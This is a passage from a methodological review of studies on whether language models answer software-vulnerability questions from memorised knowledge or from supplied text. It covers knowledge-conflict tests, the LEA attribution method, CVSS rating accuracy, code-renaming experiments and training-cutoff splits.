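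In the 2021 tests, models often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. The main model, a version of T5 trained to answer questions from a passage, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Google search questions, and up to 75% after training on questions about news. In a sample of 40 of the other answers, nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage. The alterations may have caused some of these other answers, because human graders considered only 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

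Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On questions similar to those in its training data, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to 50% or more at 11 billion. T5 also learned to ignore the passage when the passages in its training often lacked the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions when a model's training included several passages per question. These early ratios thus reflect how researchers had trained a model to use passages and are a poor guide to current assistants.

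### Ignorance can look like deference

A model that answers correctly with the original passage may have read the answer there without knowing it beforehand. In that case, it has no remembered answer to compete with the altered passage, and the ratio can be near zero for that reason alone. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that the ratio cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from a real preference for the text.

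In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models short prompts containing a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" When the statement was about a book's author, the smaller models almost never gave the true author. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author even when asked about the same books without a false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give. Questions about capitals were a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew 85% or more of the answers.

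Models' memory of vulnerabilities is closer to their memory of book authors than of capitals. In the CTIARENA tests, even GPT-5 could rarely name the flaw type without supplied text, so altering those records would mostly have shown how it responds when it doesn't remember the right answer.

Du and colleagues measure the influence of a text through the model's probabilities instead of its final answer. Their persuasion score compares the probability of each possible answer *a* before and after the model receives the text:

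score = Σ *p*(*a* | text, question) × log₂ [*p*(*a* | text, question) / *p*(*a* | question)].

Suppose a model gives SQL injection a probability of 80% and cross-site scripting, another type of web flaw, 20%. If a text that names cross-site scripting reverses these probabilities, the score is 1.2 bits. If the model had started at 50% for each and ended at the same probabilities, the score would be about 0.28 bits. The final answer is cross-site scripting in both cases, but the first score is higher because the model initially favored SQL injection. Du and colleagues call the average score over many texts the susceptibility of a question.

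The persuasion score rises with any change in the model's probabilities, including a shift towards an answer that the text does not mention. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a targeted version that measures how far the probabilities move towards a chosen answer. Both measures require access to these probabilities, which companies often restrict for commercial models.

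A simpler solution is to first ask each question without any supplied text. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in code generation, defines a model's stored knowledge as whatever it outputs without that text, right or wrong. This definition separates which source a model follows from which source is correct.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) argue in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that a conflict test mixes up where an answer comes from with how a model settles a disagreement between sources. A model that prefers the text in a conflict may still answer from memory when the text and its memory agree. To avoid this problem, the researchers built pairs of examples in which only one source can supply the answer.

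### Current models usually follow the text

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 trivia questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence stating a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a separate run on 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

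| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a very large effect on the first three. Without that instruction, Gemini followed the false sentence almost every time, but it resisted well when asked to. Testing it only without the instruction could therefore make it look unable to resist. DeepSeek's figure of 53.4% is low partly because about a quarter of its answers in the same condition matched neither source.

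Without supplied text, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 40%. But missing knowledge does not explain GPT-5.5's results. When a single prompt repeated its earlier answer and then stated the false answer, it followed the false statement on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of the 171 it had answered incorrectly.

Popularity did make a difference when the model had given its answer in a previous turn of the conversation. Claude then followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects, but only 71.7% of the most popular ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a paper based on a keynote talk, reports instead that the best predictor of resistance was whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute, and that popularity was less reliable. Jeripity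 Venkata found no effect from how often people had edited the entry on a subject, possibly because facts such as a film's director rarely change. Most vulnerability records are both obscure and fairly stable, so either finding would predict little resistance to a false record, though neither study tested vulnerability records.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, used longer passages. They first asked the models 3,629 questions about dated news events without a passage, to check what each model knew. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote three passages for each question: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one containing no answer. For events before the training cutoffs, the standard prompt told the models to use both their memory and the passage, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. When the passage supported a false answer, GPT-5.1 gave that answer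 42.7% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 33.9%, while three other models did so about 80% of the time.

Another prompt, Verify, instructed the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy and then either answer from it or abstain. With this prompt, the share of false answers rose to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and 87.0% for o4-mini. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because it abstained more often. Further tests on 902 recent events suggest that the rule about which source to prefer caused the increase in false answers. Telling models to prioritise the passage, without asking for a check, increased false answers in all five models tested.

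A model can know the correct answer and still give a false one from its prompt. GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions correctly under the standard prompt but gave the false answer under Verify. When told that the passage might be misleading and that it should put its own knowledge first, it answered 546 of them correctly, with the same false passages still in the prompt. The exact rates are less certain, because Gemini 3 Flash also judged the answers, without human checks, and whether a model counted as knowing a fact depended on a single response.

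For events after the training cutoffs, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions from memory, and GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 92.0% of the time under the standard prompt. It gave the false answer less often for older events, presumably because of what it had memorized about them.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their question about a capital with the sentence opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of memorised answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B changed by 95 percentage points. They also inserted an unrelated passage on plant cells between the false statement and the question. A 128-token passage raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but similar passages lowered that rate by up to 38.8 points in Mistral's Ministral models. A memorisation ratio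 therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a vulnerability test with different wording could give a very different figure.

### How LEA divides up an answer

LEA does not alter any facts. It takes a finished answer and assigns each token to the question, the supplied text or the model's internal knowledge. Fayyazi and colleagues applied it to 500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity from 2016 to 2025. They asked three open models, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.2-3B, how an attacker could exploit each one. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. The question contained only the CVE identifier, and there were four conditions for the supplied text:

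- no text
- generic text, such as an explanation of what a CVE is
- valid text, taken from the NVD entry for the vulnerability
- incorrect text, which described a different vulnerability

The calculation relies on linear independence among the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens. A vector is independent of others if scaling and adding them cannot reproduce it exactly. The rank of a set of vectors is the largest number of independent vectors it contains, so adding a vector raises the rank by one only if it is independent of those already in the set.

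LEA applies this test to each token of the answer twice, first on the question followed by the answer, then with the supplied text inserted between them. It uses the two results to classify the token.

| Question and answer only | With the supplied text inserted | LEA assigns the token to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | Internal knowledge |
| Independent | Dependent | Supplied text |
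| Dependent | Dependent | Question |

A token cannot change from dependent to independent, because the vectors that could reproduce it in the first pass are still there in the second. The method treats any such result as invalid.

Dividing the number of tokens in each of the three groups by the total gives that group's share. For CVE-2025-30066, for instance, one answer written with the valid record was 61% supplied text, 26% internal knowledge and 13% question. The researchers exclude common words such as "the" and "on", and tokens whose probability hardly changes when the supplied text is removed. In that answer, the word "exploits" had a probability of 77% with the record and almost zero without it, so it is counted.

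Fayyazi and colleagues tested the method by trying to identify which answers came from valid text, using only the share assigned to supplied text. They chose a threshold for each model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Threshold | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 13.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.3% | 92.7% |

Each case had valid text, generic text or no text, and about a third had valid text. A classifier that always chose "not valid" would be right 67% of the time. LEA does much better, but its accuracy does not show that the three shares measure what their names suggest.

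### Does LEA measure more than shared words?

LEA uses the vectors at layer 0, before the model has combined information from different tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Fayyazi and colleagues compared the layers for CVE-2025-30066. In the three models, 47% to 64% of the vectors were independent at layer 0, while all of them were in the later layers. The researchers conclude that models treat tokens increasingly independently as processing continues, and that layer 0 best shows how an answer depends on the supplied text.

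A simpler explanation is that the layer-0 rank test detects whether the same token has appeared before. The paper describes a layer-0 vector as the token's own vector plus a code for its position. However, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.2 all introduce position later, in the attention step that combines information from different tokens. Two occurrences of "plugin" therefore have identical vectors at layer 0, and the second always counts as dependent. A few hundred different tokens will almost always have independent vectors, because each vector has thousands of numbers.

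The published ranks fit this explanation. Roughly half the words in a text of a few hundred words are repeats, which matches the figures at layer 0. In later layers, each vector also reflects the surrounding words, so two occurrences of "plugin" have different vectors and count as independent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the question contains the word "attacker" and the record contains "SQL", "plugin" and "parameter". After filtering, the answer consists of "attacker", "sends", "crafted", "SQL", "plugin" and "parameter". LEA assigns one of the six words to the question (17%), two to internal knowledge (33%) and three to the record (50%). It would give the same result if the model had never received the record and had written those words from memory or by a lucky guess. The calculation uses only the question, the record and the finished answer, so it cannot show how the model produced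 that answer. Neither can the probability filter, which runs the model again on the finished answer with and without the record.

Synonyms cause the opposite error. Fayyazi and colleagues developed LEA partly because security writers use several names for the same thing, such as "Cross-Site Scripting" and "XSS", and a model may give these names quite different probabilities. But the two names consist of different tokens, which have different vectors at layer 0. If the record uses one name and the answer uses the other, LEA will probably attribute the name in the answer to internal knowledge, even if the model took the idea from the record.

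In the paper's example of CVE-2024-5756, the newsletter plugin record from the opening section, the model answered without the record and invented a flaw in a different product. When the researchers compared this answer with the valid record, LEA still assigned 18% of it to the record, although none of it can have come from text the model never received. The 18% is probably due to vocabulary that many vulnerability descriptions share.

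A share of 18% is also above all three thresholds. If the example and the thresholds use the same filtering, the classifier would mislabel this invented answer as one based on the valid record. However, the paper gives the same three shares for the answer written without text and the answer written from an incorrect record. Different answers would seldom produce identical shares, so one row may be a copying error, and the 18% figure may be wrong.

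LEA is still useful because an answer based on a valid record tends to repeat specific terms, such as a product or function name, that a guess would rarely contain. A very low share is therefore a good sign that an answer ignores the record, and this probably explains the high test accuracy. Simply counting the words the answer and record have in common might work about as well. But a high score on either measure can't show that the answer came from the text.

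Other attribution methods change the supplied text and measure the effect on the model. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four of these methods, though not LEA, on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They first trained three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of security documents. They then gave the models six passages with each question, three from that collection and three from outside it, and used the attribution scores to predict which passages contained knowledge the model had already stored. The best result was 52% correct, compared with an expected 50% for random labelling.

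Trinh and colleagues attribute the failure to how these methods work. Most of them remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. If the model has already learned the passage's content, removing it changes little, so the passage gets a low score, as an irrelevant one would, even when it fully supports the answer. Some of the experiment's labels may be wrong, since the models could have encountered some of the supposedly new documents in their original training. That would make the methods look worse than they are.

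LEA can make the opposite error by attributing an answer to a record that the model never received. Both scores come from a relation between the text and the answer, and that relation can look the same whether the knowledge came from memory or from the prompt.

### When the supplied record is the wrong one

Fayyazi and colleagues also asked the models about each of the 500 vulnerabilities while supplying the description of a different one. The LEA shares were nearly the same as with valid text, for both old and new vulnerabilities. They conclude that the models do not recognise individual CVEs and often assume that the supplied text is correct.

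The result supports the conclusion that models use incorrect text. In this condition, LEA compares the answer with the text the model received. A model that bases its answer on the wrong record will repeat that record's words as it would the right one's, so the shares should be similar with either record. This matters for analysts because a search system that fetches the wrong record can produce an answer that looks well supported. LEA cannot detect the mistake because it does not check whether the record belongs to the identifier in the question.

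The conclusion about recognition is much weaker. A model that had memorized all 500 records but followed its prompt would produce the same LEA shares as one that had memorized none. The trivia and news tests show that this is common. GPT-5.5 accepted false statements equally often whether or not it could give the true answer without them, and GPT-5.1 gave hundreds of false answers that it could correct after a warning. These models are much larger than the three in the LEA study, but the inference from LEA shares to recognition fails for any model that tends to follow its prompt.

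The set-up also encouraged models to follow the supplied text. The prompt in the earlier version of the paper labels the text as retrieved context and does not warn that it could be wrong. The mismatch may also have been hard to detect, because NVD descriptions usually do not mention their own identifier. A model could detect the error only if it recalled the correct record and treated the disagreement as a reason to doubt the text.

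Lai and Huang avoid this ambiguity by first testing what each model can answer without supplied text. Fayyazi and colleagues had collected answers without text for the same 500 vulnerabilities, but their results for incorrect text combine any CVEs that a model could describe unaided with those it could not.

The answers given without supplied text are better evidence that the models remember little. In one example from the earlier version, Gemma-3-27B described CVE-2016-8655, a Linux kernel flaw, as a flaw in a Microsoft graphics component. The record had been public for about eight years when Google released the model, so the training cutoff does not explain the error.

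However, the LEA results contain weak evidence of recall. The classifier separated valid text from generic or missing text perfectly for the 2025 vulnerabilities, which are all newer than the models' training data, but made some errors on earlier years. If a model remembered part of an older record, its answer without text would share more words with that record and be harder to distinguish from an answer based on the text. Chance could also explain the difference, since 2025 is only one of the ten years.

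## What happens when identifying clues are hidden or background knowledge is supplied?

An identifier or a product's name can prompt a model to recall a vulnerability, so some researchers remove such clues before asking a question. Others give the model background knowledge about similar flaws to test whether its mistakes come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning. Both methods narrow down where an answer could have come from, but neither identifies the source with certainty. Without identifiers, GPT-5 got 79% of the judgments used to calculate severity scores right, but the descriptions it read still contained product names. Background knowledge nearly doubled three models' scores on code in one programming language but sharply lowered average scores on code in other languages.

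### Rating severity without the identifier

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the descriptions from more than 31,000 CVE records from 2019 to 2024 and asked them for the eight ratings behind each CVSS severity score. The prompt included two worked examples but no identifiers. Answers were correct if they matched the published ratings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with the result of always choosing the most common rating.

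| Judgment | Most common rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (how an attacker reaches the system) | 73 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 83 | 79 | 79 |
| Attack complexity | 84 | 85 | 80 | 82 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Privileges required | 50 | 72 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 58 | 59 |
| User interaction | 63 | 89 | 88 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 78 |
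| Scope (whether the damage spreads to other components) | 68 | 77 | 71 | 73 | 76 | 70 | 69 |
| Confidentiality | 45 | 76 | 74 | 67 | 65 | 60 | 56 |
| Integrity | 37 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 56 |
| Availability | 40 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 60 | 52 | 51 |

Compared with always giving the most common rating, GPT-5 gained the most on integrity, at 41 percentage points. It gained the least on attack complexity, where 84% of records are rated "low". GPT-5 was the only model to do better there than answering "low" every time, and it did so by less than a percentage point.

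One wrong judgment can change a vulnerability's severity category. If a model rated the privileges required for CVE-2024-5756 as "low" instead of "none", the score would fall from 9.8 to 8.8, and the vulnerability would no longer count as critical. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all eight judgments right for about 15% of records. The true share is probably higher, because some ratings, such as those for confidentiality and integrity, tend to be correlated.

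Many of the errors seem to come from details missing from the descriptions. All six models gave the wrong availability rating for the same 29% of records. Help Net Security's *LLMs can assist with vulnerability scoring, but context still matters* (2025), a news report on the study, points out that a description may mention a possible crash without saying how serious the disruption would be. The models also confused flaws that require no account with those that require an ordinary one, because descriptions often leave this out. Combining all six models raised average accuracy only slightly, to 79.5% from 78.6% for GPT-5 alone, which also suggests that the descriptions lacked the necessary details.

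The published ratings are not fully reliable either. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous descriptions.

### Can a description still trigger recall?

Jafarikhah and colleagues left out the database field that lists affected products, but they do not report removing names from the vulnerability descriptions, and they counted the companies and products named there as part of their analysis. Help Net Security's statement that the models did not receive product names, software versions or vendor details is true only of the separate database fields. Many descriptions are specific enough to identify a single record. The one for CVE-2024-5756, for example, names the newsletter plugin and its last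 affected version.

When the researchers added the identifier back to 1,000 records from 2024, they saw a "large but misleading" increase in accuracy, which they attribute to models recalling the ratings from memory. If they are right, the models had memorized ratings that they did not recall from the descriptions alone, so a description is a weaker cue than an identifier. Adding the affected products and the CWE type made little difference, as one would expect if the descriptions already contained most of that information.

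But Jafarikhah and colleagues do not give the size of the increase or name the models in this comparison. The result is also hard to reconcile with the CTIARENA tests, in which GPT-5 could rarely name a flaw's type without supplied text. And the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, could not have learned records from later that year.

Jafarikhah and colleagues argue that recall alone does not explain the models' ratings, because accuracy fell when descriptions lacked important details. A model that remembered a rating would not need those details. This is a good argument about the records that all six models got wrong, but it doesn't show how they got the others right. The researchers also asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified a small sample of records. The reasons it gave included missing information and ambiguous wording, but a model's account of its own errors is weak evidence of what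 caused them.

Accuracy hardly varied with the number of companies and products named in a description (the correlation was 0.05), which seems to be weak evidence against recall. If names often triggered recall, descriptions with more names might produce better answers. But the number of names is a poor measure of how distinctive a description is, since one rare product name can identify a record better than several common ones.

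Recall of a similar record is even harder to rule out. For example, a model that had learned the ratings for the newsletter plugin's April flaw could apply them to the nearly identical June description without working out what the flaw allows. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, teaches such associations by design. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) uses this method. Removing the identifier therefore blocks the most direct cue, but the result still combines reading, general security knowledge and recall prompted by the description.

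### Supplying knowledge about similar flaws

A model that overlooks a flaw in code may lack knowledge of that kind of flaw, or may have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to separate these causes in *LLM4Vuln* by supplying the knowledge. The results here are from the June 2025 version, which tested three models that answer directly (GPT-4.1, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B) and three that reason at length first (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B).

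The models examined 294 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable. The code was in Solidity (a language for programs that run on blockchains), Java, or C and C++. The researchers varied three things separately:

- knowledge: nothing extra, reports on similar flaws, or short summaries of how such flaws arise
- code context: the function (a named block of code) on its own, or with related functions such as those it calls
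- prompt: a plain question, or instructions to work through the code step by step

For Solidity, the supplied knowledge came from 1,013 reports on earlier flaws. For the other languages, it came from example code and reports that GPT-4.1 wrote based on CWE entries. A search system then picked the three closest matches for each function. Because none of this knowledge came from the report on the flaw being tested, the model still had to find the flaw itself, unlike in tests that supply the CVE record.

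The scoring is strict about flaw types. Let *t* be the number of vulnerable functions for which a model names the right type, *w* the number it flags with the wrong type, *m* the number it misses, and *f* the number of safe functions it flags. On a scale from 0 to 100, its F1 score is

F1 = 100 × 2*t* / (2*t* + 2*w* + *f* + *m*).

A wrong type therefore carries twice the penalty of a missed flaw or a false alarm. The table gives the combined F1 scores of the six models. Each later row changes only one thing from the setup in the first.

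| Condition | Solidity | Java | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone, plain question, no added knowledge | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.8 |
| With reports on similar flaws | 16.6 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| With summaries of similar flaws | 20.4 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| With related functions | 18.4 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
| With step-by-step instructions | 23.0 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

Adding related functions had almost no effect except in C and C++. The gain there may not come only from context, because the code added for vulnerable functions included functions mentioned in the original vulnerability report, which could hint at where the flaw was. Step-by-step instructions helped in Solidity and C but not in Java.

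Added knowledge had the largest effects. On Solidity, summaries raised the average F1 of the three direct models from 9.7 to 17.7 but lowered that of the three reasoning models from 24.8 to 22.0. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may already have enough of this knowledge. They also argue that Solidity flaws often depend on a program's business logic, which training data covers less well than the common flaws of Java and C.

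Poor search results could explain much of the decline in Java, so the lower scores do not show that the models already knew what the summaries contained. When the researchers checked 100 cases in each language, the retrieved text matched the actual flaw in 68 cases for Solidity but only 36 for Java. The prompt also told the model to judge the code based on the supplied text. A model that followed this instruction when given an unrelated report would often find no match and call the code safe. The six models did call more of the vulnerable Java functions safe when given summaries, 43% compared with 16% without them.

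Gains can be misleading too. Phi-3-mini's F1 on Solidity rose from 14.4 to 23.5 with summaries, yet it flagged every function as vulnerable with or without them. It improved only at naming the type of flaw, which it got right for 35% of the vulnerable functions instead of 22%, and it may have taken the type from the summary.

Sun and colleagues also used their method on four blockchain projects that paid rewards for finding flaws. After a brief manual check, they submitted 29 reports, and reviewers confirmed 14 as real vulnerabilities. Because these flaws were new, the model was probably not recalling published records of them. This is better evidence of applied knowledge than a score on old code, but it does not show how much the supplied summaries contributed, because there was no comparison run without them.

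The experiment measures the effect of adding each kind of text. It does not isolate reasoning, because a model given no added knowledge can still use what it learned in training.

### Adding a description to the code

In *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*, Yin, Ni and Wang (2024) asked open models from 2023 to rate the severity of vulnerable C code as low, medium or high, with and without information about the flaw. With the code alone, accuracy ranged from 26% to 42%, not far from the 33% expected from guessing. With the added information, it ranged from 27% to 56%. DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, WizardCoder and Mistral improved, while StarCoder and Phi-2 got worse, possibly because they handle long prompts poorly.

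The added information was the CVE description, the project and file names, and the developers' note about the fix. The models received all of this at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to the description alone. In one example, CodeLlama corrected its rating of a Linux flaw from medium to high. According to the description, local users could gain privileges, and the model may have inferred the severity from that. But the flaw's identifier dates from 2011, twelve years before CodeLlama came out, so the file name and description could also have prompted the model to recall the record.

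Another example suggests that code alone can lead a model to recall memorized details. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama to write CVE descriptions and gave it the code for an Android flaw. Its output listed exactly the same affected Android versions as the real CVE description, although source code would not normally contain that list. But it gave the wrong cause and internal bug number.

The researchers interpret similar output from another model, CodeT5+, as a sign that it understood the flaw. Recall of related Android records better explains the version list, and both models got the flaw's cause wrong, although the code could have revealed it.

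Fine-tuning also raised severity accuracy to between 76% and 86%, a much larger gain than the added information produced. But the data set has nearly three vulnerable functions for each vulnerability, and the researchers split it into training and test sets by function. Some test functions therefore probably had the same vulnerability, and the same severity rating, as functions in the training data.

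### Renaming functions and variables

Renaming functions and variables consistently does not change what code does. It therefore removes a possible cue for recall without changing the correct answer, unlike altering the facts in a passage.

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, made many small changes to code and asked models whether it was vulnerable. In their best-known result, these changes led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4, but those figures also cover changes other than renaming, such as adding library functions. They tested each kind of renaming on 12 pieces of code, with three prompts per model. The table uses their more detailed results to separate the effect of renaming, and shows the share of answers that went from right to wrong.

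| Model | Random function or parameter names | Variables named after security problems | Safe function named "vulnerable" | Unsafe function named "non_vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| PaLM 2 (chat version) | 10% | 8% | 22% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 (code version) | 0% | 3% | 33% | 47% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 4% | 6% | 31% | 58% |

Random renaming had little effect. Across the five models, it changed 4% of the answers from right to wrong, while inserting blank spaces changed 5%. GPT-4 also sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes under random renaming are probably noise. These percentages are only a rough guide to differences between models, because answers that were already wrong could not be counted as getting worse.

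Misleading names had a much larger effect than random ones, especially on PaLM 2 and CodeLlama. This probably wasn't because the models failed to recall memorised code, since random names would disguise it just as well and had little effect. Ullah and colleagues also wrote the examples by hand, although at least one closely resembles a published example on MITRE's CWE pages, which the models may have seen in training. The models apparently used a function's name as evidence of whether it was safe. This could also be why a model gives a wrong answer after names are changed in code from a public CVE record, even though the result looks like a failure of recall.

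An answer that stays the same after renaming is also ambiguous. The model might have recognised memorised code from its structure, which renaming leaves intact, or it might have analysed the code correctly both times.

Sun and colleagues later tested newer models on real Solidity code, both in its original form and after GPT-4.1 had renamed the functions and variables and rewritten the comments. These changes were meant to reduce the influence of memorisation and left the statements as they were. Across the twelve combinations of knowledge, context and prompt, the combined F1 score on renamed code was always within 1.6 points of the score on the original, and it was higher in eight.

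Individual models' scores changed more, but not in a consistent direction. With no added knowledge or related functions, DeepSeek-R1's F1 on the plain question fell from 17.8 to 10.9 after renaming, while QwQ-32B's F1 with step-by-step instructions rose from 42.7 to 50.7. There were only 51 vulnerable Solidity functions, so a few different answers can cause swings of this size.

Llama-3-8B's F1 fell from 11.8 to 7.8 after renaming, with the plain question and no added text, even though it should not have learned the auditors' findings. Its training data ends in March 2023, and the Solidity test code comes from projects that auditors examined from August 2023 onwards. A similar fall in a model with a later cutoff would therefore not by itself show that the model had memorised the code.

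## Do models do worse on vulnerabilities published after their training data ends?

If a model has memorised many vulnerability records, it should do better on vulnerabilities from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Published results are mixed. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 found lower scores on newer vulnerabilities, while two others found slightly higher scores for most models. None of these studies reliably measures memory, because the cutoff dates were uncertain and the older and newer questions also differed in other ways.

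### The reasoning behind a temporal split

On older questions, a model's expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, as in the opening section, where *k* is the share it recalls and *g* its success rate on the rest. If *h* is its success rate on newer questions, which it cannot have memorised, the drop is

older score − newer score = *k*(1 − *g*) + (*g* − *h*).

The term *k*(1 − *g*) is the contribution of memory, and *g* − *h* is the difference in difficulty between the two groups. The same drop in score can therefore reflect very different amounts of recall, depending on the difference in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 70% on older questions and 60% on newer ones. If the two groups are equally hard without memory, *g* is also 60%, and the model recalled 25% of the older answers. If the newer questions are 10 points harder, *g* is 70% and the model recalled none. If they are 10 points easier,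 *g* is 50% and the model recalled 40%.

Researchers can attribute the whole drop to memory only if they assume that they know the training cutoff, that the training data contains nothing about the newer vulnerabilities, and that the older and newer vulnerabilities are equally difficult. They can rarely check these assumptions for commercial models, because most companies do not publish their training data.

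A temporal split still helps assess whether a detector can find flaws disclosed after its training, even if the reason for a gap between scores on older and newer vulnerabilities is unknown. *From Lab to Reality* (2025), a study of vulnerability detectors, points out that good results on a random split do not show this ability.

### Uncertain cutoff dates

Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these dates do not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and user feedback collected afterwards can add a little newer information. A company can also put recent facts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question.

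Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When first asked about a 2023 meeting between presidents Biden and Xi, it replied that it had no record of one. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess based on October newspaper reports of a possible visit, rather than a leak from later training data. The researchers suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

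Published lists of training cutoffs also contradict each other. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2023 for GPT-4o and November 2023 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) give April 2023 and September 2024 for the same models in *SecureMind*, a system for testing how well models find and repair memory bugs. A vulnerability from February 2024 would therefore fall after Gemini's cutoff on the first list but before it on the second. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing all ten of their models on vulnerabilities reported after September 2024, the latest cutoff on their list, but this left them no older vulnerabilities for comparison.

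A model's knowledge can also end well before the developer's stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated events. It estimates that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ends in September 2023, but lists OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024 and the model's self-reported cutoff as September 2021.

*Dated Data* (2024) instead measured how well a model predicts successive versions of the same document. The version it predicts best marks the effective cutoff for that source. Effective cutoffs often differed greatly from declared ones, partly because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material and partly because developers do not remove all duplicates. A model may therefore have learned mainly an outdated version of a vulnerability record, even if the revision came before its declared cutoff.

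An error in the stated training cutoff, in either direction, tends to hide the effect of memory. If the true cutoff is earlier than the stated one, the "older" group includes vulnerabilities published after the training data ends. If the true cutoff is later, the "newer" group includes some published before the training data ends.

### Information that comes before the CVE record

Dozono and colleagues note that fixes and technical details usually appear before the CVE record. The vulnerable code may be years older than the record, and the set of Java vulnerabilities they used does not include the date each flaw entered the code.

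How much this early material helps a model depends on the question. A model trained on the vulnerable code alone has learned what the program looks like, but without a label marking the code as unsafe. If its training data also includes the fix or a discussion of the bug, it may have learned the answer without a CVE record.

*Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) used 25 vulnerabilities disclosed after 1 January 2024 to test a method for finding the code change that fixed a flaw. It concludes from the dates that information about these vulnerabilities was "completely absent" from the model's training data. The dates make it unlikely that the training data included their published CVE records, but it could still have included the fixes or earlier bug reports.

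*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used 24 code samples in its real-world tests, 21 of them from versions saved after August 2025, the stated training cutoff of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that these versions may still contain older code. They also read the models' session logs and found no sign that the models explicitly relied on CVE records or known fixes. This is weak evidence that the models weren't answering from memory, since a model can use something it has learned without mentioning it.

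### Differences between older and newer vulnerabilities

The mix of products and flaw types changes from year to year, and so do the people who write and label the records. For example, NIST changed its policy in April 2026, so a test that takes its answers from the NVD may compare older severity scores by NIST's analysts with newer ones by software makers.

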